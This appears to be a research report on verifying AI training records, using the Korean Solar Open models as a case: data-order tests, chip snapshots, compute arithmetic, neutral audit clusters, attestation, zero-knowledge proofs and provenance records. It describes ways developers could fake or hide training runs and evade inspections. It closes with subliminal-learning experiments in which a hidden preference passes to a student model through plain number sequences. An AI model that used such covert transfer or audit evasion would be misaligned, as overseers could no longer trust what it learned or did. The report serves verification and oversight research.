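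A commitment prevents both tricks. If the developer deposits a hash of the data order before training starts, it cannot later rearrange the documents to suit the finished model. The seed rule that Choi and colleagues proposed is stricter because it derives the order from the data.

The data also has to be properly shuffled. Upstage tightened its filters from phase to phase in Solar Open's pretraining, so the later text was probably cleaner and easier for any good model to predict. A test across the whole run could therefore find a correlation even with models unrelated to Upstage. The verifier should test each phase separately, which Kuditipudi and colleagues say is valid if the developer shuffled the data within each phase. Marin's faulty shuffle, which left similar texts close together, would make the p-values unreliable.

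For this test, the developer could disclose the order of only part of its data, such as its Wikipedia articles, or it could run the test privately. Alibaba, for instance, could check whether Pangu shows traces of the order in which Qwen2.5-14B saw its training data, and nobody outside Alibaba could do so without that order.

### Snapshots from the chips

The checks described so far test a model the verifier already knows about. To find a training run the developer never mentioned, the verifier needs evidence from the hardware.

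Shavit proposes that AI chips occasionally save a copy of whatever weights are in their memory. Large models do not fit on one chip, so each snapshot would contain only a piece of the model. The chip's firmware (its built-in software) would save the snapshots automatically, and the chip would have to prove that it was running the approved firmware. The scheme is meant to work even if a government tries to tamper with its own chips.

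Inspectors would then pick chips at random and read their snapshots. For each snapshot, the developer would have to produce the transcript of a training run, and the two sides would check together that the run leads to the weights in the snapshot. A snapshot that fits no declared run would be evidence of a hidden one. To protect trade secrets, inspectors would see only hashes of the weights.

Sampling works well against large hidden runs. Suppose a developer has 1,000 chips and secretly uses 100 of them. If every chip saved at least one snapshot during the run, the probability that an inspector who checks 44 chips finds at least one of the 100 is

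1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 99 percent

If the developer used only one chip, the same inspection would find that chip about 4 percent of the time. That rate is acceptable if the rule is about large training runs. The inspector also needs a complete list of chips to sample from, so Shavit wants chip-making countries to track where each chip goes.

Hashes are hard to use in practice because an ordinary replay does not reproduce the weights exactly. The developer would have to save exactly what was in memory when the snapshot was taken, or train with software that makes exact replays possible.

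Snapshots would be valuable for checking an ordinary log because they are dated and the developer does not choose when the chip saves them. A developer could still invent a loss curve, but it would also need checkpoints that agree with the weights in the snapshots, which it had no chance to prepare. There is no sign that the GPUs in South Korea's project save anything like this, so evaluators there would have to rely on simpler records, such as the GPU-hours on the provider's bill.

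### Checking the computation behind Solar Open 2

Upstage's *Solar Open 2*, the model's page on Hugging Face, lists 15 billion active weights, about 12 trillion pretraining tokens and 2 million GPU-hours on Nvidia B200s. A verifier can check whether these figures are compatible. At six operations per active weight and token, pretraining took

6 × 15 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If a B200 can perform at most 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the run needed at least 133,000 GPU-hours. Using 8-bit arithmetic, which is typically about twice as fast, would halve that minimum.

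No real run gets close to the GPUs' peak speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. If Solar Open 100B's pretraining took 66 days on 480 GPUs, it averaged about 23 percent of their 16-bit peak. At the same speed, Solar Open 2 would have needed about 580,000 GPU-hours.

| Assumption | GPU-hours for pretraining |
| --- | --- |
| B200 at its 8-bit peak | 67,000 |
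| B200 at its 16-bit peak | 133,000 |
| Speed of Solar Open 100B's pretraining | 580,000 |
| Upstage's reported total for training | 2,000,000 |

The reported total is therefore possible, but about 1.4 million GPU-hours remain unexplained. The smaller experiments in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* that have published token counts would have taken only about 6,000 GPU-hours at the same speed. Post-training is a more likely explanation. Upstage trained twelve specialist models, each with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then combined them into one. Reinforcement learning uses GPUs inefficiently, as Morrison and colleagues found for Olmo 3. Pretraining may also have run more slowly than before because of the new attention layers and sequences of up to a million tokens.

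Pretraining would account for 29 percent of the total. This is not suspicious, because the final runs made up a smaller share in the development of Olmo 3. But the model's page gives only the total, so a reader cannot tell how much each stage used or whether the figure includes failed runs.

Upstage's total also fits within the time available. From the ministry's first decision on 15 January to the deadline at the end of June, 768 GPUs could supply about 3.1 million GPU-hours. That is about 1.1 million more than the total, enough to pretrain a model like Solar Open 2 almost two more times.

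This kind of check can expose an impossible claim. If the provider had billed Upstage for only 50,000 GPU-hours, Upstage would have had to train on fewer tokens than it claimed, use other GPUs or start from a largely finished model. A bill above the minimum needed for the claimed training is weak evidence that the training happened, because a team that copied a foreign model could run unrelated work on its GPUs until the bill looked right.

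The figures also need to come from different parties. Anyone can count Solar Open 2's weights in the published files, but the token count and GPU-hours come from Upstage. A developer that invented both could easily make them agree. A bill from the GPU provider would be independent evidence of the hours, and the data-order test could give some evidence of the token count.

### Which combinations are strongest

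Two checks are worth combining if a lie that passes one is likely to fail the other. Suppose a team secretly starts from a public model and then trains it on the declared data in the declared order. The GPU-hours match the declared run, the model has memorized the right text, and replays of later segments succeed. An independence test against the public model would probably still expose the copy. How long the evidence survives is uncertain, because Llemma's 750 billion tokens of further training are less than 4 percent of what Solar Open was trained on.

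If the team started from a model that is not public, the verifier has nothing to compare the weights with. The verifier then needs the checkpoint from step 0, a hash of it that the team deposited at the time, and a replay of the first training steps. These, together with an independence test against the leading public models, are the strongest evidence that a model is original. The independence test would still work if the team had forged its record.

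A team could also attach a true record to the wrong model by training one model honestly, keeping perfect logs, and then submitting a better model that it had copied. Neither the GPU bill nor a replay of that training run would reveal the switch, but the verifier could catch it by comparing the submitted weights with the last checkpoint in the record. If the team says it fine-tuned the submitted model further, an exact comparison no longer works, but the data-order test can still work.

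An inspector can use billed GPU-hours and chip snapshots together to check for hidden runs. The billed hours limit how much computation the team could have hidden, and the snapshots help establish what the chips were doing in that time. Without snapshots, an inspector who finds a million unexplained GPU-hours has to ask the team for more logs.

South Korea already has most of what it needs for the other checks. TTA has received model files and checkpoints, and the government pays for the GPUs. It mainly lacks a commitment to the order of the training data. Each team could make one by depositing a single hash before pretraining, at almost no cost. The team could later show TTA the positions of a few hundred thousand passages, with proof that they match the hash.

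## Can a log be verified without revealing data and weights?

A verifier that replays part of a training run needs the developer's data, code, settings and full checkpoints, which a company that sells access to its model usually wants to keep secret. The weights of a model like Solar Open fit on a portable drive, so one careless or dishonest auditor could leak the whole product. Choi and colleagues trust the verifier to keep secrets and leave this problem to future work. South Korea similarly trusted TTA.

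That may be good enough for a national testing body and a handful of domestic companies. It would not satisfy two rival governments, or a company that thinks hackers might break into its auditor's computers. Researchers have proposed replaying the training inside a sealed computing cluster, having the chips sign statements about what they ran, and proving the computation cryptographically. Software developers already use a simpler method, signed records of where a file came from. These methods differ mainly in whom each side has to trust.

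### A neutral cluster

Shavit proposes running the check on machines that both sides trust. The developer supplies its secret files, the verifier supplies its program, and only the verdict comes out. He describes the procedure in an appendix:

1. During training, the developer saves a transcript that similar machines could replay.
2. At intervals, the developer sends the verifier hashes of these files and of the snapshots that its chips have logged. It may also have to disclose some plain numbers, such as how far the weights moved between checkpoints, to help the verifier decide where to look.
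3. The verifier chooses which segments to replay and which other material it needs, such as a random sample of the training data. At this point it has seen only hashes.
4. The verifier gives the cluster the hashes of the chosen files, and the developer gives it the files. The cluster checks that they match.
5. The cluster runs the verifier's program. After replaying a segment, it compares part of the result with the weights in a chip's snapshot. (Without snapshots, it could use the developer's next checkpoint.)
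6. The cluster reports that the developer passed or failed, and a failure leads to an investigation. After a pass, the verifier can run other programs on the files, for example to test the model on agreed benchmarks or look for forbidden material in the sampled data.

The verifier has to trust the cluster to compute correctly. The developer has to trust that it cannot send out or keep anything, so Shavit wants it to have no outside connection and no permanent storage. A third party could run the cluster, or the two sides could oversee it together if they cannot agree on a third party. They would still have to agree on who supplies the machines, because the verifier might suspect that the developer's chips are rigged, and the developer might suspect that the verifier's machines contain a hidden disk.

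Even a yes-or-no verdict can leak secrets if the verifier may run any program. For example, it could test whether the learning rate was above the midpoint of a range, then repeat the test on the half that contains the rate. Ten verdicts would narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original size. The developer should therefore read each program before it runs.

This conflicts with another of Shavit's ideas, that verifiers could keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that developers cannot prepare for them. As a compromise, verifiers could reveal a test only after the developer has deposited the hashes of its training record. The developer could no longer change that record, but it would know the test next time.

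The cluster can be much smaller than the one that trained the model. The 300 short replays of Solar Open would take two days on 480 GPUs, or about 20 days on 48 if speed fell in proportion. But the developer would have to bring in about 500 TB of files, and the cluster would need compatible chips. Shavit suggests one cluster for each type of training chip, but concedes that maintaining them may be hard. Alternatively, the developer could rerun a segment in its own data center and hand over extra checkpoints from that segment. The cluster would then only have to test those checkpoints, which might not require hardware for large-scale training.

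Shavit expects developers to accept a 1 percent overhead much more readily than a 20 percent one, and 300 short replays would add close to 1 percent. He also warns, citing the history of arms control, that the strictest checks may make countries less likely to comply.

There seems to be no public example of a neutral cluster built to audit training. But building one would require no new science beyond what replay already needs, and a government that rents GPUs for developers could set aside a few machines for it.

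### Attestation by the chips

With attestation, the hardware that trains the model signs a statement about what it ran. The verifier doesn't have to repeat the computation or see the data, but it has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

The statement depends on a chain of signatures and hashes. The manufacturer puts a private key inside each chip, where nobody should be able to read it, and signs a certificate for the matching public key. When the machine starts, a small piece of built-in code hashes the firmware before running it. The firmware then hashes the next layer of software, and so on up to the training program, which hashes the data batches and checkpoints. The chip signs these hashes together with a random number that the verifier has just sent, which prevents the developer from reusing an old statement.

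The verifier checks the chip's signature against the certificate and the certificate against the manufacturer's public key. It then compares the hash of the training program with the hash of a program it has approved. To approve the program, somebody has to read the code or trust someone who has read it. If the developer won't show its source code to the verifier, that review could take place inside a neutral cluster.

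Nvidia's data-center GPUs since the H100, including the B200s that Upstage used, have a confidential-computing mode. In this mode, the GPU encrypts its traffic with the host processor and can sign a report on its own firmware and settings. The report does not cover the training script, which runs on the host processor, so the host needs its own attestation feature, such as AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. The training software would also have to hash the data, since neither chip distinguishes training data from other files.

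Attestation is harder for a large run. With eight GPUs per machine, Upstage's 480 GPUs would fill 60 machines. Each machine would have to attest, and the software would have to protect the traffic between them. There seems to be no published case of a developer pretraining a large model this way. The developer also has to turn attestation on before training starts, so it is too late for Solar Open 100B.

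According to Shavit, someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation. An attacker who extracts the private key can sign any statement. Most such attacks leave physical damage, however, so he proposes that inspectors examine a random sample of chips, preferably ones sealed in tamper-evident packaging. Renting GPUs reduces the risk, because the developer would need the provider's help to physically access the hardware.

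The chipmaker could also collude with the developer by signing firmware with a hidden flaw. Shavit recommends open designs for the part of the chip that stores keys and checks firmware, so that outsiders can look for back doors. By 2023, when he wrote, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to adopt one such design, Caliptra.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, object that only a handful of companies make this hardware, and that an international agreement cannot depend on any one company's supply chain. They expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years to reach regulators. The objection is strong for an agreement between the United States and China, because China would have to accept an American company's signature as evidence about American training runs. It matters less for a Korean subsidy, since the ministry has little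 reason to think Nvidia would help Upstage cheat.

### Proving one training step without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a computation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. Both sides have to trust the cryptography and the software that implements it, but not each other or a chipmaker.

Consider a model with a single weight w, which multiplies an input x to predict a target y. If the loss is half the squared error, one training step consists of four equations:

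prediction = w × x

error = prediction − y

gradient = error × x

new weight = w − learning rate × gradient

With a weight of 3, an input of 2, a target of 5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction is 6, the error is 1, the gradient is 2 and the new weight is 2.8. The developer publishes commitments to the old weight, the data and the new weight, then proves that the hidden numbers satisfy the four equations that produce these results. If the developer had used a target other than the committed one or skipped the update, at least one equation would fail.

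A real training step has billions of such equations, most of them in matrix multiplications. Each entry of a matrix product is a long sum, and most provers for large models check such sums with a method called sumcheck. The developer expresses the terms as values of a polynomial f with n variables, each either 0 or 1, so the sum has 2ⁿ terms. The check then works as follows:

1. The developer adds up the terms over every variable except the first, and sends the result as a polynomial g(X).
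2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the claimed total.
3. The verifier picks a random number r. The developer now has to prove that g(r) is correct, which is a claim about a sum with half as many terms.

They repeat this for each variable until only one value of f is left, which the verifier checks against the commitment. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds.

A developer that lies about the total must also send a false g, because the true one would fail the addition check. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so the false g is very unlikely to match the true one at a random r. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws r from about 2²⁵⁴ numbers, so the chance that the lie goes undetected is negligible. The developer's messages could reveal information about the data, so the software hides them inside commitments too. It can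 also compute r by hashing the earlier messages, so the two sides need not be online at the same time.

Functions such as exponentials do not fit easily into equations of this kind, so the developer instead proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table. A single table covering every possible input would be huge, so Liao and colleagues split each input to the exponential into five parts, look up each part in a table of 65,536 entries and multiply the results.

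### How far proofs of training have come

Early work dealt with very simple models. Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, proved the training of a logistic regression, which has one weight per input feature plus a constant. Srivastava and colleagues report that the proof took 72 seconds and 350 MB for one pass over 262,144 examples.

Proofs for neural networks soon followed. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented Kaizen, a system tested on an image classifier. Kaizen merges the proofs of successive training steps, so the final proof stays the same size however long training lasts. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) did something similar for a recurrent network, an older type of model that processes a sequence one element at a time.

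For the largest model in these experiments, which has 13 billion parameters, Liao and colleagues proved fine-tuning with LoRA, not pretraining. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, often called an adapter. The proof covers the forward and backward calculations through the whole model, but it can skip the gradients of the frozen weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also describes proofs for adapters, and adds rules about the data. Its proofs fail if the developer uses a forbidden example, exceeds a quota or changes the order of the updates.

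| Work | Model | Proving time per step | Size | Checking time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024 | Image classifier, 10 million parameters | 15 minutes | 1.63 MB proof | 0.13 seconds |
| Li and Fan, 2025 | Recurrent network, 12 million | 70 seconds | 165 KB proof | 0.02 seconds |
| Liao and colleagues, 2025 | Language model, 13 billion, adapter only | 249 seconds, plus 554 for commitments | 233 MB of commitments | 3.7 seconds |

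Proofs take seconds at most to check but are extremely slow to produce. Liao and colleagues' slowest test took over 13 minutes for one training example on an Nvidia A100. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) estimate that proving an adapter step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, excluding the commitments. On Kaizen's image-classification task, Srivastava and colleagues' replay method takes 6 seconds per step instead of 15 minutes, but it reveals the data to the auditor.

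By a rough estimate, this method is far too slow for pretraining. Solar Open has about as many active weights as the 13-billion-parameter model, and Upstage trained it on 13,440 sequences per step. At 249 seconds per sequence, proving one step would take 480 A100s about two hours, and proving all 358,000 steps would take the same GPUs about 79 years. Newer GPUs would be faster, but the estimate excludes the time needed for the commitments and for the gradients that adapter training can skip.

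Even at two hours per step, the method could be useful if someone extended it to pretraining. A developer could then prove the random initialization and the first few steps, where it would be easiest to catch a developer who had secretly started from someone else's weights.

Another difficulty is that existing proof systems for large models use whole numbers rather than the rounded floating-point numbers GPUs use in training, so the proof describes a slightly different computation. This may be acceptable for checking a single answer, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that it is not acceptable for training, where the aim is to show what the GPUs did.

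### Cheaper proofs that cover less

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design that avoids proving every operation. The developer first commits to its training procedure, data and initial weights. During training, the GPUs hash intermediate results in every layer, and an auditor's device hashes the traffic between machines. Without this device, a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened.

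The auditor then picks steps to challenge. The developer reruns a chosen step on its own GPUs and feeds the intermediate results into a program that produces the proof. The program checks that these results match the earlier hashes and tests a random sample of the operations with the same floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs used. The auditor never sees the data, the weights or the model's architecture.

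For a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the researchers estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million on a budget of $100 million. Most of the added cost comes from making the GPUs produce identical results every time, and the estimate for that part is based on a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. The total does not include the cost of producing the proofs.

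Nobody has built the complete system. The researchers think a usable prototype would take about 36 months, and they list 13 open problems. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, so it could not be used for Solar Open. The auditor would also need physical access to the network, which brings back some of the trust problems that proofs are supposed to remove.

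A developer can also prove something about the finished model instead of its training. In the scheme by Liang and colleagues, the developer commits to the weights, the auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on that text. Because the commitment comes first, the developer cannot adjust the model to the test. Proving the main operations for a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds. This could help an evaluator test a closed model, but it would not show whether the model was original or copied.

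Proofs of a model's answers are improving faster than proofs of training. Xia and colleagues list a company's claim to prove the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second on one H100. The claim comes from a blog post without peer review, so it needs independent confirmation. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared four vendors and found that none offered such proofs as a product.

### Signed provenance records

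A signed provenance record is a short statement that gives a file's hash, who produced the file, when, and from which other files. Software developers use these records to let users check where a program came from. In the in-toto format, for example, each step of building a program gets a signed list of the files that went in and came out. A related project, Sigstore, keeps a public log of signatures in which later changes are easy to detect.

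The same method would work for models. When Upstage made Solar Open 2, it could have signed a record with the hashes of the Solar Open 100B checkpoint, the conversion program and the first checkpoint of the new run. TTA could have added its own signature and the date it received the files. Hashing even 1.4 TB takes little time compared with training.

A signed record proves that someone vouched for a file, but not that they told the truth. A team that started from someone else's model could validly sign a statement that it had started from random weights, though it would then struggle to deny having made the claim. Records are more convincing when several independent parties sign them. For example, a GPU provider could sign the hours used, and a data broker could sign the hash of the dataset it sold.

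The hashes in a record can still reveal which public datasets the developer used, because a competitor could hash a public dataset and check whether the result appears in the record. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random string to each file before hashing it, and revealing the string only to the verifier.

*ZKPROV* (2025) combines signed datasets with zero-knowledge proofs so that a developer can link a model's answers to datasets an authority has approved, without revealing their contents. To save computation, the system does not verify the training steps, so it provides much weaker evidence of how the model learned than replaying the training would.

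### What would work on a frontier-scale run today

| Method | What it proves | What stays secret | Added cost | Largest demonstrated scale | Who must be trusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral cluster | The replayed segments lead to the recorded weights | Data, code and weights | About 3% of training for 300 short replays, plus a secure site | No known cluster; exact replay at 1.61 billion parameters | Whoever supplies and guards the cluster |
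| Attestation | Approved software ran on files with certain hashes | Data and weights; reviewers may need the code | Probably low, but unmeasured for large pretraining runs | Available on commercial GPUs; no known large pretraining run | The chipmakers, and anyone with physical access |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Each update follows from the committed data and weights | Data and weights | About 1,000 times the computation | 13 billion parameters, adapter updates only | The cryptography and its software |
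| Signed provenance record | Who vouched for a file, and when | The file's contents | Almost none | No technical limit on model size | The people who sign |

Developers could sign provenance records for a frontier model today, but they could not produce full zero-knowledge proofs of its training. Attestation is possible in principle for a new run, but no one has tried it at that scale, and the first developer to do so would risk delays.

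A neutral cluster is the most practical way to test whether a large training record is true, once someone has measured how much faithful replays differ at that scale. The developer of a very valuable model would probably want the cluster inside its own data center, where a few disconnected machines could run the replays under joint guard without the weights leaving the building. Shavit expects some developers to refuse to let inspectors in, and those developers would have to move the files to a neutral site instead.

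Attestation may be most useful inside the cluster that runs the audit. The machines there could sign a statement of which program they are running, so the developer could confirm that they are running the program it had read and agreed to. A few audit machines are much easier to attest than the thousands used for training, and a fault in one would delay an audit rather than a training run.

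## What does a true log still not prove?

If a verifier has replayed enough of a model's training to be confident that the log is genuine, they know how the developer got from the first weights to the last. They may still not know who wrote the training text or whether the developer serves that model to its users, and many public disputes are about questions like these.

### Borrowed designs and synthetic data

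A developer that trained every part of a model from random initialization did not inherit any weights, but it may still have copied the architecture. Lim Jung-hwan, Motif's chief executive, told ZDNet Korea that an architecture is like one of Nvidia's chip designs, and the weights are like the chips that TSMC manufactures. In that analogy, a training log is the factory's record, which is poor evidence of who designed the chip. ZDNet Korea cites DeepSeek as a developer that made a real design contribution, because it used the transformer like everyone else but devised a more efficient form of attention. To judge such a contribution, an evaluator has to compare the architecture with published ones and read the experiments behind the developer's choices.

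Synthetic data can also make a model depend on someone else's model. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Murati's company built its first model, Inkling, from scratch, but in the final training phase it used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Raschka adds that this data was used for supervised fine-tuning at the start of post-training, and that most of the post-training compute then went into reinforcement learning.

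So Inkling was trained from scratch and also partly distilled. A reader would learn nothing about Kimi from even a perfect pretraining log, with random weights at step 0 and a continuous path through 45 trillion tokens. A list of the fine-tuning files might not help either if their names don't identify the model that wrote them. The synthetic data section of Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* is one sentence, which says that the company generates and uses such data. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found "almost nothing of interest" in the document.

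How much this dependence matters is debatable. If Moonshot stopped releasing models, Inkling would still work, because Thinking Machines has all the weights. But the company would need another teacher for its next model, or would have to produce more of the examples itself.

Upstage used synthetic data on a much larger scale. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report*, about 23 percent of Solar Open's pretraining tokens, or 4.5 trillion, were synthetic. The share rose from 10 percent in the first phase to 64 percent in a later one. Upstage generated this text with its Solar Pro 2 and with other open models that it does not name.

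GLM-4.5-Air, the model that Ko accused Upstage of copying, had a small part in Solar Open's training. To find difficult questions, Upstage collected about 140,000 answers from GLM-4.5-Air, Alibaba's Qwen-3-30B and Solar Pro 2. It used them to train a classifier, on the theory that strong models disagree more about difficult questions. Upstage then used the classifier to help choose questions for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. GLM's answers therefore influenced which questions Solar Open was trained on, although this did not transfer any weights. A log of Solar Open's training would contain the chosen questions but not the reason for choosing them.

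To trace this kind of influence, an evaluator needs a generation record for each synthetic file that lists the model and version, the prompts, the settings and the date. If the generator was an open model and the developer also saved the random seeds, the evaluator can regenerate a sample and compare it with the original. For a closed model, the best independent evidence is the provider's record of who requested what.

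### The dispute over Claude's answers

The largest distillation dispute so far is based on provider records. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses and request details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

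Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) extended the accusation to seven Chinese companies. It attributed the most exchanges to Alibaba, over 151 million between May and July. Anthropic claims that Alibaba used Claude's answers to help train three generations of Qwen models.

The accused dispute this or have not answered. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* quotes China's Commerce Ministry, which sees "no factual or legal basis" for accusations of industrial-scale distillation. In July, after US officials made a similar claim about Moonshot's Kimi K3, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence and that some credited the model's own technical innovations. Sources later accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of copying capabilities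 from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that similar outputs alone do not prove that one company trained on another's.

Anthropic's records are better evidence than similar outputs because they concern actual requests. But Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls against China, and its reports give totals and descriptions rather than the underlying records. The records are also stronger evidence of who collected Claude's answers than of what those companies later did with them.

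Even if Moonshot published the complete training log for Kimi K3 and proved that training began from random weights, Anthropic's accusation that the model was distilled from Claude would be as plausible as before. A test of shared weights would not help, since it classifies a distilled model as independent. To check the accusation, the two companies would need to compare Claude's stored answers with Moonshot's training text, perhaps inside a neutral cluster so that neither had to show its files to the other.

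Even that comparison could miss a lot, because developers often rewrite generated text before they train on it. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, a summary of a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated and processed them with GPT-4o mini, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train a Qwen model. A search for o1's original sentences would not find the translated ones. An auditor would need the file's history from before it became training data.

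Dependence can also pass through several companies. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on Claude's answers, then Inkling may have learned something from Claude indirectly. Anthropic does not say which Kimi models it means, and Thinking Machines could keep perfect records of its own work and still be unable to find out whether Kimi K2.5 was trained on Claude's answers.

### Permission to use the data

A true training log does not prove that the developer had a license for its data. Two developers could train on the same e-book, one with a license from the publisher and the other with a copy downloaded from a pirate site. If the files are identical, so are their hashes, and the two training logs will look the same. The difference is in the purchase records and the license, which are not part of training.

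Permission can also depend on what the developer is making. Mediafax notes that distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop rival models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms are similar. So the same file of answers could be acceptable in one model's training data and a breach of contract in another's. It is unsettled whether it is anything worse than a breach of contract. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation is theft at all if nobody can hold copyright in an AI's output, a legal question that could not be settled by keeping a better log.

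Upstage says it generated its synthetic data only with open models, partly to comply with licenses. A transcript could confirm which files Upstage used, but a reviewer would still have to read the license of each model that generated the data. The reviewer would also have to check the rights to the 400 billion tokens that Upstage extracted from PDF documents, which may belong to many owners.

According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who got them from apps and services that had logged the conversations. If so, an invoice would prove that SenseTime paid for the transcripts, but not that the vendors had the right to sell them.

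A true log also doesn't prove that people consented to the use of their personal data. Anthropic also claims that Xiaomi saved users' conversations with Xiaomi's MiMo models, some containing names, contact details and company information, and ran them through Claude to make training data. Even if Xiaomi recorded every conversation accurately, a regulator would need the terms users had accepted at the time, and the privacy laws of the countries where they live, to find out whether Xiaomi was allowed to use them.

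### Runs that are not in the record

A genuine log may leave out part of a product. For example, a log of Naver Cloud's language model would have left out the borrowed encoder. A log may also leave out whole runs, and small runs are hard to detect from GPU-hours.

The experiments behind Solar Open's architecture show that an important run can be small. Upstage's 10-billion-parameter prototype had about 1 billion active weights, and its stability tests used 50 to 100 billion tokens. At Solar Open's pretraining speed, training the prototype on 100 billion tokens would take about 320 GPU-hours, or 40 minutes on the full cluster, which is less than 0.05 percent of the main run.

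Harmful fine-tuning could take even less compute. Training a copy of Solar Open on 100 million tokens of cyberattack code would take about four GPU-hours at the same speed, or 15 minutes on 16 GPUs. Nobody would notice this on a bill for hundreds of thousands of hours. Snapshots from the chips would not help much either. If the developer had 1,000 chips, an inspector would have to examine about 170 of them for a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the 16 used. That chip would also need to have saved a snapshot during those 15 minutes.

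For small runs, a regulator can realistically get at most a signed list of everything the developer trained. The list could be false, but if someone later discovered a missing run, the developer could not claim that nobody had asked.

### Is the logged model the one that users get?

Most people use AI models through a company's service and never see the weights, so they have to trust that the company runs the model it advertises. In its September report, Anthropic accused Moonshot of silently forwarding almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presenting the answers as Kimi's. It accused DeepSeek of doing the same to some customers who used coding tools. NDTV Profit reports that Moonshot declined to comment and that DeepSeek did not respond to a request outside business hours. If the accusation against Moonshot is true, even a flawless training log for Kimi would not have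 helped those customers find out where their answers came from.

Matching commitments can close most of this gap:

1. At the end of training, the developer deposits a hash of the final weights.
2. The server that answers users hashes the weights it loads, and its chips sign the hash.
3. The user or an auditor compares the two hashes.

The server also has to sign each answer. Otherwise a company could load the right model on an attested machine and send the requests somewhere else. A simpler check, if the weights are public, is for customers to put the same questions to a copy they run themselves and ask the company for an explanation if the answers differ consistently.

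Any later change to the weights breaks the match. The change may be harmless, such as converting the weights to a smaller number format to save memory, or it may be another round of fine-tuning that gives the model a new ability or removes a safeguard. A test of shared weights could show that the new model descends from the old one, but not what the fine-tuning was for. The developer therefore has to extend the record with each change by committing to the old weights, the program and data that changed them, and the new weights.

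This is easier with LoRA, which trains only a small adapter. For each matrix of original weights W₀, the model uses

W = W₀ + (α / r) × B × A

where A and B are the two small matrices of the adapter, r is its rank, which sets how complicated the change can be, and α sets its strength. If the developer keeps the adapter in a separate file, the hash of W₀ still matches the original training record. Only the adapter needs a new log.

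Outsiders can fine-tune open models too. Thinking Machines released Inkling's weights and lets customers fine-tune the model on its Tinker platform. Each customer's version needs its own record, which the customer may have no reason to keep.

A company can also change a model's behavior without altering the weights. For example, Inkling spends more or less effort depending on its system message, an instruction that comes before the user's text. A commitment that covers only the weights would not reveal a change to that message.

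### Why a good log does not make a model safe

The loss is an average, so rare behavior hardly affects it. Suppose a certain phrase makes a model misbehave, and the phrase occurs in one of every 100,000 test passages. Even if the loss on that passage is 5 higher than normal, the average rises by only 0.00005. The two logs of one Pythia model differed by almost 400 times that amount at the same steps.

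Benchmark scores cover only what was tested. During pretraining, Upstage tracked Solar Open with MMLU, MMLU-Pro and HellaSwag, which test knowledge and common sense. A model could score highly on all three and still help someone plan a cyberattack.

An inspector with the full transcript could read the training data as well. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that even this can fail, because a model can pick up a trait from text that has no visible connection to it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small open models, largely following the original design:

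1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never saw the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favorite animal was, 100 times each.

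In one test with a Qwen model, where the animal was a wolf, the original model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers and the best student did so in 50.4 percent. An inspector who read all 10,000 training examples would have found only numbers.

The instruction seems to change which digits the teacher tends to choose. A student that learns to imitate those choices also shifts toward the preference behind them. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effect disappeared when researchers left out the digits that teacher and student would have predicted differently.

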